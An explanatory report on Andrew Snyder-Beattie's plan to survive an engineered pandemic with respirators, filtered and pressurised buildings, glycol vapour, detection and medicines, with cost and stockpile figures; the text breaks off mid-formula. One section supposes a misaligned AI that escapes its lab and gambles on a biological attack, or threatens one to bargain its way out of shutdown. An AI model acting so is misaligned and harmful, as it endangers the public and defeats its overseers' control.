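# Andrew Snyder-Beattie's low-tech plan for surviving an engineered pandemic

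## The threat the plan is meant to meet, and AI's part in it

The four pillars plan is a proposal for keeping most people alive, and basic services running, through a pandemic engineered to kill. Its author, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, studied economics and runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy when the plan came out. He presented it on 2 October 2025 in an essay and a long companion interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 12 August, on the podcast of the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

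Many of the plan's ideas predate it. In the essay, Snyder-Beattie credits Adin Richards and Damon Binder with much of the underlying research, and says that Carl Shulman, who writes on long-run risks, had outlined similar proposals before. Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley had also drawn up a list of biosecurity projects some years earlier. The list included better protective equipment, physical methods of sterilisation, a centre for early detection and a set of refuges, which Snyder-Beattie estimated very roughly would cost $100–300 million each. They favoured physical barriers because an attacker cannot easily engineer a pathogen to get past them. They were not ready to recommend medicines as a general focus, partly because some of that research could have harmful side effects. The 2025 plan also favours barriers, but aims to protect whole populations, mostly in the buildings they already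 use.

The first pillar is protective equipment, chiefly reusable respirators for people who must leave home. The second is biohardening, which means using filters, air pressure, vapours, light or disinfectants to keep a building free of pathogens. The third is detection, which means noticing a new pathogen before it has infected a large share of the population. The fourth is medical countermeasures, which include vaccines, antibiotics, antivirals and other treatments. Snyder-Beattie expects that only medicine can end a very bad outbreak, and he describes the rest of the plan as a way to gain time for it. The physical measures are pathogen-agnostic, meaning they work without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen is coming.

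This report uses two measures of protection. A protection factor is the concentration of particles outside a mask or room divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 lets in 1% of particles. A log reduction expresses the same cut in powers of ten, so a factor of 100 is two logs and a factor of 1,000 is three. When air passes through two independent barriers, their factors multiply and their logs add. For example, someone wearing a two-log mask in a room that provides a one-log reduction breathes air with a thousandth of the particle concentration outdoors.

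Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and spends most of his budget on it, for instance on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on safeguards for AI models. The four pillars are meant for use if prevention fails.

### People, places and mirror bacteria

The plan distinguishes two kinds of threat. A human-to-human threat is a pathogen that people catch from infected people, as with influenza or COVID-19. An environment-to-human threat persists in soil, dust, water or air, so people can catch it with no infected person nearby. Staying at home and keeping a distance already provide much of the protection needed against a human-to-human threat. The second pillar becomes necessary when the threat is environmental, because the outside air is itself hazardous.

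The distinction also matters for a common argument that disease cannot wipe out humanity, which Wiblin raised with Snyder-Beattie. The argument is that a pathogen that quickly kills nearly everyone it infects will run out of people to carry it. Snyder-Beattie replied that this holds only under certain conditions. A pathogen that lives in the environment doesn't need living human carriers, and some natural infections, such as HIV, take eight to ten years to cause severe illness.

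Snyder-Beattie's worst case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, each the mirror image of the other. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems have adapted to molecules of the usual handedness, so most immune systems in people and other animals, and possibly in plants, might fail to recognise such an organism or break it down. He compares the outcome to a whole world living without an immune system. He estimates that all the antibiotics the US produces, including those that go to farms, would cover only about a tenth of its population, who would have to take them every day for life.

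Snyder-Beattie imagines mirror bacteria spreading almost everywhere in trace amounts, but he does not claim they would overrun the planet. They would escape the viruses and grazing microbes that limit ordinary bacteria, but they would also find less to eat and adapt more slowly. How bad their spread would be is very uncertain. He puts the chance that a release tomorrow would be catastrophic at more than 10% and probably not more than 80%.

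Crops would be at risk too. One of Snyder-Beattie's researchers examined an extreme case in which every crop dies at the worst point of the season and none ever grows again. The researcher concluded that the United States could feed its population for 500 years on bacteria that live on natural gas, with about 18 months of food in the supply chain to cover the changeover. Snyder-Beattie put the cost of the industrial plant at $200 billion, then later corrected it to nearer $500 billion. Partly for this reason, he ranks attacks on agriculture well below attacks on people, though he concedes that having to protect people and replace farming at the same time would be grim.

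Several laboratories once saw building a mirror organism as an exciting goal, and the US National Science Foundation gave about $4 million towards exploring it. Snyder-Beattie says most of the researchers who had wanted to build one now lead the effort to make it taboo. When Wiblin described the field as close to unanimous, Snyder-Beattie replied "Almost", without saying who disagreed. By 2026 his colleagues were describing it as the scientific consensus that mirror bacteria should never be built.

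Scientists who agree that nobody should build the organism can still disagree about how likely it is to be catastrophic, and they have yet to settle where to draw the line between permitted and banned work. Most mirror-image molecules are harmless, so banning them all would stop a lot of safe research. Wiblin worried that each permitted step would leave less for a reckless person to do later. Snyder-Beattie agreed, though much work still remains. He cites an estimate of $500 million for making mirror bacteria, while Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had about $3 million a year for its chemical and biological weapons.

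### How likely, and from whom

Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival within our lifetimes at 1 to 3%. For ordinary pandemics, he cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of roughly even odds of one at least as bad as COVID-19 in the next 25 years. That estimate is supported by the historical record of outbreaks. No catastrophe that threatens human survival has yet happened, so the 1 to 3% figure is the judgement of someone who has thought about the question for years, not the output of a model. The 10% and 80% figures for mirror bacteria are also judgements.

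His other figures show how imprecise such estimates are. He used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria alone at 1 to 2%, and thinks the scientists' change of mind has cut that by a factor of two to four, "so maybe that's down to 0.25%". But those ranges give anything from 0.25% to 1%, and he reaches 0.25% only by combining the lowest starting estimate with the largest cut.

The comparison with AI has also shifted. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that AI might matter 10 to 100 times more than biosecurity from a long-term perspective. In the interview, he said the gap was probably no more than tenfold, but he illustrated it with a 30% chance of extinction from AI against his own 1 to 3% from biology, which is a gap of 10 to 30 times. His case for working on biology therefore relies on his other points, that the problem is more tractable and that fewer than 100 people work full-time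 on its worst cases.

Snyder-Beattie's precedent for who might do it is the Soviet Union, which employed tens of thousands of scientists on biological weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, in breach of the treaty that bans them. He considers it a strong objection that a contagious weapon would spread back to the state that used it. But he replies that a state may want such a weapon to retaliate after it has been hit, and that the bureaucracy running a weapons programme develops interests of its own. The Soviet programme, for example, put a lot of money into smallpox, whether or not that made strategic sense.

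It is less clear than the interview suggests whether states are doing such work today. Snyder-Beattie said that the US State Department believes both Russia and North Korea have active offensive programmes. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) supports him on North Korea, quoting the department's finding of a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. The accusation against Russia is an old one. The Arms Control Association (2005) reported the department's charge that Moscow still maintained an offensive programme, and the association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a later finding that Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to comply with the treaty. The Washington Times (2025) described the department's position that year more mildly, as concern about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran.

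In 2026 a colleague on Snyder-Beattie's own team wrote that a recent US intelligence report seems to imply that Russia has no active bioweapons programme, and did not know what to make of it. The colleague probably meant the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment, which came out on 18 March according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Kyiv Security Forum's summary, *The US Intelligence Community’s Annual Report on Security Threats* (2026), lists Russia with China and North Korea under chemical and biological threats, but its details about Russia are all chemical. The agencies also expect Moscow to keep respecting limits on large-scale use of biological weapons unless the war in Ukraine changes markedly. If this is the report the colleague meant, it does not mention a Russian bioweapons programme, which is weaker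 evidence than a finding that none exists. The evidence for a North Korean programme looks firmer.

### Two ways AI adds to the danger

One way AI could add to the threat is by giving bad actors expert advice. Wiblin raised this possibility, and said that work that once took a Soviet-style programme with thousands of staff might some day take dozens of people. He was most concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers cannot withdraw them or enforce safeguards on the copies. Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was troubling, but said that an attacker would still need to get hold of physical materials, and that screening at that point could stop some attacks. When discussing mirror bacteria, he described a slower version of the same process, in which AI lowers the technical barriers over decades until many more people can do the work.

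In the other route, the attacker is an AI system with aims of its own, which might gamble on a biological attack to weaken humanity and then rebuild on its own terms. Snyder-Beattie raised this possibility, crediting Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and earlier guest on the podcast. Wiblin added that disease cannot hurt an AI, and that an AI might only need to threaten an attack to bargain its way out of a shutdown, though he called all this "a bit speculative". Snyder-Beattie concluded that a population with good defences makes a poor target, so the defences might discourage an attack as well as reduce its harm.

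There is far more evidence on the first route. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates such risks, calls the difference between getting one synthesised answer and hunting for the pieces "pretty stark", though early sceptics argued that chatbots offered nothing a search engine did not. In Anthropic's controlled trial of Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, participants with the model produced plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of a group with only the internet. OpenAI rated one of its own agents "high" for biological risk because it expected the system to give novices meaningful help. Someone with a better plan would still have to make it work in the laboratory, and biology is notoriously fiddly, as both men acknowledged.

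Such findings suggest that AI helps novices more than experts. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center likewise regard lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate risk of misuse, since a model can replace some of the know-how that used to take decades to acquire. Specialised biological design tools matter more for what skilled people can do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) found "steady, incremental progress" in AI-enabled biological tools in its spring 2026 scan, along with coding agents that make computational biology easier to enter. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* says that turning an AI design into a working biological agent is not trivial, but that the obstacles keep shrinking.

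Safeguards on AI models are uneven. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reported that, as of September 2025, the leading US models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices build biological weapons. Chinese models had comparable abilities and complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the report is more likely to understate their current abilities than overstate them. It also noted that few actors have both the ability and the wish to cause mass casualties, and 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* observes that few people seek to use disease as a weapon. Since AI mostly affects ability, how much it raises the total risk depends on how many people already have the wish and lack only the means, and nobody has a good count of them.

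Snyder-Beattie wants the defences in place within about two and a half years, partly because he thinks that is feasible. He says even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify the hurry.

### Can the defender win?

Most people who think about biological weapons assume that the attacker has the advantage, and Snyder-Beattie agrees when it comes to cost. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. He estimates an attacker's costs at between $100,000 and $1 million, so the defender spends 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. He knows of no other area of national security where the ratio is so lopsided.

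A defender with a bad cost ratio can still win. Snyder-Beattie separates the cost of defence from whether any amount of spending would be enough. Before missile defence, he says, a country facing nuclear attack could do almost nothing at any price. He thinks biology is different because a pathogen has to physically reach a body. Walls block it, filters catch it, and because it is so small, heat, ultraviolet light and common chemicals destroy it. Wiblin adds that humans can study a pathogen and design defences against it, while the pathogen can adapt only through evolution, which is slower. Snyder-Beattie points out that evolution also does not select for killing people.

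Snyder-Beattie offers two thought experiments. In the first, one person sits in a box, and an attacker and a defender can each release any biological or chemical agent into it. He thinks the attacker probably wins. In the second, ten people sit in ten connected boxes, and the attacker infects the first person. The defender may not be able to save that person but can wall off the other nine. He argues that real populations resemble the ten boxes because people live spread out and it is hard to deliver anything physical to all of them.

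The second experiment is more realistic, but it favors the defender by assuming that someone knows which box is infected, that the materials for the wall are available, and that nobody has to pass between the boxes to keep the water running. Most of the plan is an attempt to make those assumptions true. The experiment fits an environment-to-human pathogen less well, because the contamination is then in the passage, where every box gets its air. Unlike the wall, a filter only reduces the dose, dividing it by the filter's protection factor. Whether the remaining dose is small enough depends on how much of the pathogen is outside, which nobody knows for mirror bacteria.

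Even with cheap equipment, defense would still cost far more than attack. At the price Snyder-Beattie hopes for, respirators for 30 million American workers would cost $300 million, which is 300 times his higher estimate of the attacker's costs. But a government or even a group of donors could afford that, which matters more than the cost ratio to a defender who mainly wants to survive. The respirators would also protect against any airborne pathogen, whereas a vaccine stockpile covers one disease.

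### Whether advanced AI makes the plan pointless

Wiblin told Snyder-Beattie he had heard people who expect very powerful AI soon argue that work on respirators and filters is wasted. In their view, an AI that shared human interests would devise far better defences, while one trying to kill people would release ten diseases in quick succession, and respirators would not save anyone.

In reply to the hope that friendly AI would protect people, Snyder-Beattie argues that a weaker hostile system could do great damage before a smarter friendly one had made enough equipment to stop it. AI speeds up work with information more than it speeds up factories. A harmful design is a small amount of information, while protection for a whole population consists largely of goods that have to be manufactured and delivered to people's homes. When Wiblin imagined asking a friendly superintelligence for a plan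 and hearing that people should obviously wear masks, Snyder-Beattie added "Wish we had made the masks" as the rest of its answer.

He replies to the pessimistic half that there are many possibilities besides a friendly AI and an all-powerful hostile one. He describes a system that has escaped its laboratory, is not wildly superintelligent, and expects more capable rivals from other laboratories before long. Such a system might take a gamble with poor odds, and decent defences could decide whether it succeeds. He also expects there to be many AI systems with odd motives, and many people using them. His example was ChaosGPT, an early, unsuccessful project in which someone gave a GPT-4-based agent the goal of destroying humanity, more or less as a joke.

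The reply is persuasive for the period when AI can design things faster than anyone can build them. Wiblin himself qualified it with the words "especially early on". If AI comes to run factories as well as it writes code, the lag between design and production will shrink, and stocks made in advance will lose some of their value. Snyder-Beattie also makes no promise that the plan would work against a hostile system that far outmatches humanity. He and Wiblin use the term "window of vulnerability" for the time between when someone can make a catastrophic weapon and when defences are widespread enough to defeat it. Nobody knows how long that window will last, and the weapon may already be possible. Since the equipment needs only existing technology, Snyder-Beattie sees no reason to wait for AI to build it.

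## Respirators for the people who must go out

The first pillar concentrates on the lungs because Snyder-Beattie considers them the easiest way into the body. People have to keep breathing, and the lungs have a surface area that he compares to a tennis court, about 10,000 times that of the eyes. Other routes are easier to block, since people can sterilise food, water and surfaces, and dry skin keeps out most pathogens. Wealthy countries have largely stopped waterborne diseases but still suffer pandemics of airborne ones. The comparison with the eyes applies to fine particles floating in a room. Droplets and dirty fingers can still carry a pathogen to the eyes, but goggles or a visor are much easier to improvise than a good mask.

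### How the mask works

Snyder-Beattie recommends the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask that seals to the face and takes replaceable filters. The wearer breathes in air through the filters and through any gap at the edge of the mask. If 1% of the air leaks in around the edge, the protection factor cannot exceed 100, however good the filters are. The filters also limit protection. An N95 filter, the usual grade in US disposable masks, must stop at least 95% of test particles, which guarantees a factor of only 20 against the particle sizes that are hardest to catch. A P100 filter stops 99.97%.

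In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie held up the EM Pro, a respirator made from a single piece of moulded silicone. The wearer can take out the filters and put the rest in a dishwasher. The filters trap particles mechanically, whereas many disposable masks depend on an electric charge that fades. Snyder-Beattie says the filters last six months, while BlueDot, a non-profit that trains people for work on biosecurity and AI safety, says 6 to 12 months. In dusty workplaces, filters can clog within 30 days. A new set costs about $10.

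Snyder-Beattie compares five kinds of equipment in his essay. A powered respirator uses a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air into a mask or hood, and a sealed suit has its own air tank.

| Equipment | Price per unit | Daily cost per person, over six months | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents | under 10 |
| N95, single-use | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents | 10 to 100 |
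| Elastomeric half-mask | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents | 100 to over 1,000 |
| Powered respirator | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 | about 10,000 |
| Sealed suit with air tank | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 | about 1 million |

A worker gets through an N95 every couple of days, so six months' supply costs $45 to $90. One reusable elastomeric mask costs about the same or less. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* that elastomerics take up 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s. Sealed suits protect best, but a $5 refill of air lasts only 30 to 60 minutes.

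These protection factors assume that people wear the equipment properly. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lets employers assume a factor of only 10 for any half-mask, disposable or elastomeric, even after a fit test. Snyder-Beattie's figure of 100 is closer to what a well-fitted wearer usually gets, while OSHA's is closer to what an employer can rely on for nearly everyone.

### Two masks against measles

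Many elastomerics have a valve that lets the wearer's breath out unfiltered, so they protect only the wearer. Newer models, such as the Comfort-Air Nx from Dentec Safety (2022) and the EM Pro, also filter the air going out, which is called source control. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear such a mask with a protection factor of 100, the two factors multiply to 10,000.

Snyder-Beattie tests this figure against measles, the most contagious virus known. He assumes that someone with measles infects at most one person about every four minutes in a typical workplace. With 10,000 times less exposure, each infection would take 40,000 minutes of contact, which is about 28 days without a break or 83 eight-hour shifts. A worker who was contagious for ten shifts would infect 0.12 other people on average. This is far below one, so the outbreak would die out.

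The calculation holds only if both masks fit well, both people wear them constantly, and the risk of infection is proportional to the dose. If the healthy worker unmasks for a half-hour lunch beside an infected colleague who stays masked, that half hour delivers nearly seven times the dose of the other seven and a half hours of the shift. If both unmask, half an hour is long enough, at the measles rate, for seven infections. Critical workers, the people who must leave home to keep power, water, food and hospitals running, would therefore need somewhere separate to eat.

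Poor fit does similar damage, because the shortfalls of the two masks multiply. If each mask achieves only OSHA's protection factor of 10, the two together give a factor of 100, and the 28 days shrink to less than seven hours.

Snyder-Beattie put the conclusion more strongly in the interview than in writing. He told Wiblin that basically nothing gets through a factor of 10,000, but his essay says it "might be sufficient" even in the worst case. A future pathogen could be more contagious than measles, though he argues that the amount of aerosol people breathe out limits how contagious a pathogen can be. The measles figures support the written version, since they show that transmission would become rare, which is enough to stop an outbreak but doesn't make any one worker safe.

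The calculation fails for an environment-to-human threat, because nobody can put a mask on soil or dust. Only the worker's own mask reduces the dose, by a factor of 100, so an eight-hour shift outdoors delivers the same dose as about five minutes without a mask. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is "a decent chance" that this exposure to mirror bacteria would be survivable, but he is less confident than he is about human-to-human threats. Some elastomeric respirators regularly exceed a protection factor of 300 or even 1,000, and some military gas masks exceed 10,000, at a higher price. He also suggests adding improvised powered air supplies over the mask.

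### How many masks, and at what price

The case for giving masks to critical workers first is that other people can stay at home only if those workers keep working. In BlueDot's account, a lockdown holds only while food, water and energy keep arriving. If the people who supply them fear infecting their families, they stop going to work, and cold and hungry households then have to go out.

Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that the United States would need to protect between 12 and 45 million people to keep its infrastructure from collapsing. The Federation of American Scientists counts about 50 million essential workers. Its count is probably higher because many jobs considered essential in ordinary times could stop for a few months. Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million masks.

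In the interview he priced them at $10 each with a storage life of 20 years, which comes to 50 cents per person per year. His essay gives current prices of $20 to $80, and a footnote gives a typical recommended storage life of about five years. With those figures the result changes a good deal:

| Price per mask | Storage life | Cost per person per year | Cost of 30 million masks |
|---|---|---|---|
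| $10 | 20 years | $0.50 | $300 million |
| $20 | 5 years | $4 | $600 million |
| $80 | 5 years | $16 | $2.4 billion |

The annual cost is 8 to 32 times higher than in his example. A buyer who followed the five-year recommendation would also have to replace the stock three times to cover 20 years.

Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million masks for less than $500 million, which requires a price below about $17 each, less than the cheapest elastomeric in his table. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), proposed that the US government start with 200,000 masks for about $10 million, or $50 each. Snyder-Beattie is "reasonably confident" of reaching $10 by replacing medical-grade silicone with food-grade, using one filter instead of two, dropping the logo and ordering in far larger quantities. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to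 make elastomerics for under $5, though a low factory price doesn't show that a mask seals well or lasts.

Storage life is the less certain of the two numbers. Snyder-Beattie says current testing suggests the masks last 20 years, but that more tests would be good. Elsewhere in the essay he says they can last more than ten. The Federation of American Scientists gives ten years for many facepieces and five for the filters, and estimates that they would cost an employer around $3 per critical worker per year. For masks on sale now, $3 seems a fairer figure than 50 cents.

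A mask may also still work after its recommended life ends. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which approves respirators, suggests checking old stock by taking 40 units at random from each production lot and running three pass-or-fail laboratory tests (*New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). If elastomerics continue to pass tests like these, owners could keep them well beyond the printed date.

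A government could afford even the most expensive version in the table, which would cost $480 million a year. Snyder-Beattie says the US spends roughly $10 billion a year on missile defence. The price matters much more for his other idea, that a group of philanthropists could buy the masks if governments did not. Such a group could afford $300 million, but few donors would commit $2.4 billion and then the same amount again five years later.

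### Fit and long wear

Snyder-Beattie says the EM Pro fits 90% of faces at the first attempt, without training. Even if he is right, 3 million of 30 million workers would have a mask that leaked. Official advice treats elastomerics much like N95s. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* urges employers to stock the exact models on which their staff have passed a fit test, so that nobody has to be tested again on a new one. The Federation of American Scientists, which strongly favours elastomerics, lists removing the need for fit testing as one improvement that future designs might bring.

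There is better evidence from hospitals, where staff at least get training. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2018 that elastomerics were effective and viable for protecting health workers, according to the American Hospital Association (2018). They also found problems with storage, disinfection, training and comfort. NIOSH later followed health and first-responder organisations for a year after the national stockpile sent them elastomerics in 2021 and 2022. Haas and Edirisooriya, who reported on that evaluation, noted a gap in research on elastomerics as the main respirator in health care. Wearing one through every shift for months is harder than putting one on for a single patient.

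Snyder-Beattie admits that condensation builds up in the masks over long periods. He says health workers dislike them because they make speech harder to understand and look a little frightening, but the Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which workers preferred them to N95s in risky environments. Both can be true, because people put up with more discomfort when they feel in danger.

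He relies on the same point to answer the objection that many people refused masks during COVID-19. He thinks COVID-19 was deadly enough to kill many people but too mild to make everyone take drastic measures, and that people would wear the mask if infection meant almost certain death. This is plausible once the deaths are visible, but less so in the first weeks, when masks would prevent the most infections. The National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026) reports that when bird flu reached US dairy herds, many cows fell ill but few people did, and many farmers thought the risk was low. Most of the employers California's health department contacted had a limited understanding of respirators.

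Beards break the mask's seal, and Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that his would be "a bit of a problem". Some people keep a beard for religious reasons, and others have assistive devices that get in the way. The Federation of American Scientists suggests powered respirators for workers who cannot wear a half-mask. Those with loose-fitting hoods do not need a seal, but powered respirators are loud and expensive. If only 1% of 30 million workers needed one, they would cost $180–750 million at the essay's prices, which could exceed the cost of all the $10 masks.

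### Getting masks to people in time

Snyder-Beattie's goal is for most of the world's critical workers to have an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours. In the interview he imagined a power plant worker waking up to find one on the doorstep, and said distribution was "not some hard technical problem". Wiblin pointed out that most American and British homes get a delivery every day, though he spoke of reaching them within a few days.

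A reader of the essay objected that this would be much harder than an ordinary disaster response, because the emergency would be everywhere at once and no unaffected region could send help. Somebody would need to have stored the masks in the right places, know who should get them, find enough people willing to move them and prevent theft. The reader also asked whether the $500 million covered all of this. Another commenter replied that the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs supply chains for the US military and other federal agencies, would probably coordinate the work. The agency has the network, though drivers would need masks before they could deliver any. The commenter didn't say whether the $500 million would be enough.

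It would be better to store the respirators in workplaces before a pandemic starts. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government require organisations that receive federal emergency-preparedness money to have at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker. Each one takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug, so a workplace with fewer than 50 staff could keep its supply in a cardboard box. Staff could try them on in advance and find out who needs a different type. But thousands of employers would have to track expiry dates and replace filters, and some would neglect to.

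Employment rules could also slow the distribution of respirators. US employers normally have to run a full respiratory protection programme, including medical evaluations, before they hand out elastomerics. OSHA has relaxed these rules in past pandemics, and the Federation of American Scientists wants it to announce in advance when it would do so again. OSHA has since proposed dropping the medical evaluation for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026). If the change goes no further, employers will still need medical evaluations for elastomerics, the masks Snyder-Beattie prefers.

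Most of these arrangements assume a rich country with good records and reliable deliveries. Snyder-Beattie expects that other countries could protect their workers at a similar cost per person. Wiblin roughly estimated that there are a billion essential workers worldwide. Respirators for all of them would cost $10 billion at $10 each, or $40 billion at the $40 that the EM Pro's maker was charging when the essay came out. A country that could not pay would depend on donors or on richer countries' surplus.

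### What exists so far

The main problem with the US Strategic National Stockpile's N95s in 2020 was that there were too few to cover essential workers, according to Snyder-Beattie's published correction to his interview with Wiblin. He had told Wiblin that the stockpile held plenty, but that they had expired and their elastic had broken. The correction says that many of the reports of failed elastic concerned private stockpiles. The US health department said in March 2020 that the stockpile held about 1% of the masks that health workers would need in a full-blown pandemic. Fresher masks would not have made up so large a shortage, though age was also a problem. Nicole McCullough of the manufacturer 3M said at a National Academies workshop that the stockpile had held products past their shelf life.

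The stockpile had grown to about 540 million N95s by 2022. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that this would last 50 million essential workers about ten days at one mask a day. In early 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported in *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk in Emergencies* that the great majority of the stockpile's respirators were still foreign-made disposables, and that raising production in an emergency can take months. Federal departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, 9% of Snyder-Beattie's target.

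Some donors were already paying for advocacy before the plan came out. In *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy*, Founders Pledge announced $539,800 for the Johns Hopkins center to persuade Congress to stock better respirators. The grant roughly tripled the center's resources for that work. Founders Pledge also gave $84,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that researches protective equipment, for a workshop in Singapore with several populous Asian countries. Soon after the interview, BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working full-time on pandemic mask stockpiles. It estimated that a stockpile for North America would cost $1–20 billion, and began looking for experienced entrepreneurs to work on the problem.

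In the interview, Snyder-Beattie said his team was setting up a non-profit to make and distribute the masks. By 2026 his programme was funding one called ProEquip, which a colleague described as "already working toward" a stockpile for US essential workers. That wording suggests the stockpile was not yet complete. The National Academies' *Committee on Personal Protective Equipment for Workplace Safety and Health Agenda* (2026) lists ProEquip's representative, Rodney Hehenberger, on a June panel about what help stockpile managers need from NIOSH.

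In March 2026 the maker of the ElastoMaskPro, apparently the model from the interview, voluntarily gave up NIOSH's approval for the N95 version, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026). The notice gives no reason, so it isn't evidence that the mask failed. But nobody may now sell or use that version as an approved respirator. Anyone planning to buy millions of masks would have to choose a design that is currently approved.

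The same colleague set a goal for three countries with a combined population of at least 500 million to have enough respirators by the end of 2027 to cover all their critical workers for six months. This is more modest than reaching most of the world's critical workers, and N95s and powered respirators count toward it as well as elastomerics. N95s would be a poor way to meet it, since 30 million workers using one every two days would need about 2.7 billion over six months.

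One reader of the colleague's list suggested that people also buy a reusable mask for their own household, so that it wouldn't have to be distributed in an emergency. A mask costs $20 to $80, which many families in rich countries can afford. Household purchases do less to keep power stations running, unless the buyers work there. People would also have to buy early, because in an emergency households would be competing with critical workers for the same stock.

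## Making buildings safe to breathe in

People have to take their respirators off to eat, drink and wash, and few could sleep in one for months. If the pathogen spreads from person to person, they can take them off fairly safely in any room with no infected person in it. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that cleaning the air would be a useful extra in this case, especially in hospitals full of coughing patients. If the pathogen spreads from the environment to people, clean indoor air becomes necessary.

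Some people without a working immune system have already lived in spaces that keep pathogens out. David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency, survived for 12 years in a sterile room and a plastic enclosure. Laboratories keep mice without immune systems alive behind plastic sheets and air filters. The hard part is protecting whole populations this way. Snyder-Beattie wants a guidebook or an AI assistant that would let randomly chosen people convert a building within two weeks, cutting the pathogens that enter from outside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He thinks that, if this is possible at all, $5–10 million a year could achieve it by the end of 2027.

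### Filtered air under pressure

The usual method in clean rooms is to blow outdoor air into the building through a filter. The extra air raises the indoor pressure slightly, so air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. High-efficiency (HEPA) filters remove more than 99% of particles of every size, according to Harvard Healthy Buildings' *Do-It-Yourself Portable Air Cleaners*.

Pressurising a room matters as much as filtering its air. *CBR Threat Protection* (2020), a US government guide to safe rooms, ranks a room with filters alone below one that is also pressurised, because wind and rising warm air still drive unfiltered air inside. To achieve a thousandfold reduction in airborne pathogens, no more than 0.1% of the incoming air can bypass the filter.

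Many houses are too leaky to pressurise easily. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a manual by someone who has run thousands of leakage tests on US buildings, suggests pressurising most houses to at least about 25 pascals, and more in windy places. An average older house in the US northeast leaks around 4,000 cubic feet of air a minute at 50 pascals. Leakage usually rises with roughly the 0.65 power of pressure, so the same house would leak about 2,500 cubic feet a minute at 25 pascals. Careful sealing might reduce that to between 1,700 and 1,900. Furnace and air-conditioning fans move 800 to 2,000 cubic feet a minute, and less with a dense filter.

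Snyder-Beattie says that about 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, but many of those fans would struggle to pressurise a whole house. In his essay, he suggests that kitchen and bathroom fans, which move hundreds of cubic metres an hour, could pressurise most houses. The leaky house above would need more than 4,000. For houses like that, *Surviving Mirror Life* recommends sealing off part of the building and pressurising only that part.

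Very airtight modern houses are easier to make safe, and reversing the exhaust fan in their ventilation system might be enough. Some homes have no ducts or large fans. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, chillphysicsenjoyer describes trying to seal a naturally ventilated British flat with insulation foam. Snyder-Beattie says offices or shopping malls might be better refuges than houses. However, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considers the protection in most commercial buildings inadequate, partly because of how owners configure and maintain them.

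There are also too few HEPA filters for whole populations. The first ones, made during the Manhattan Project, were stacks of glass fibre, and Snyder-Beattie says the fibres in ordinary house insulation are even better. A filter needs a few kilograms of fibre per square metre, and the average house contains hundreds of times the amount required. He stresses that the idea is still theoretical. An improvised filter would have to be very large to let enough air through, and someone would need to check that it didn't shed glass into the room.

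### Glycol vapour

Another approach is to kill the microbes that get inside. Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol evaporate into room air and kill airborne microbes, probably by damaging their membranes and drying them out. The vapour works at concentrations too low to see. Households could spread it with a humidifier or by hanging up a towel soaked in glycol.

Snyder-Beattie cites 1940s trials, in military barracks and elsewhere, that found the vapour cut airborne pathogens roughly 10,000-fold. According to the published transcript, children's and military hospitals used it too. He notes that 10,000-fold is close to a best case, and expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a real building because air keeps moving in and out.

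The gap follows from a simple balance. Suppose outdoor air replaces the air in a room *a* times an hour, and the vapour kills pathogens at a rate of *k* per hour. Pathogens enter in proportion to *a*, and they leave or die in proportion to *a* + *k*. Once the two flows balance, the concentration indoors is *a*/(*a* + *k*) of the concentration outdoors, so:

reduction = 1 + *k*/*a*

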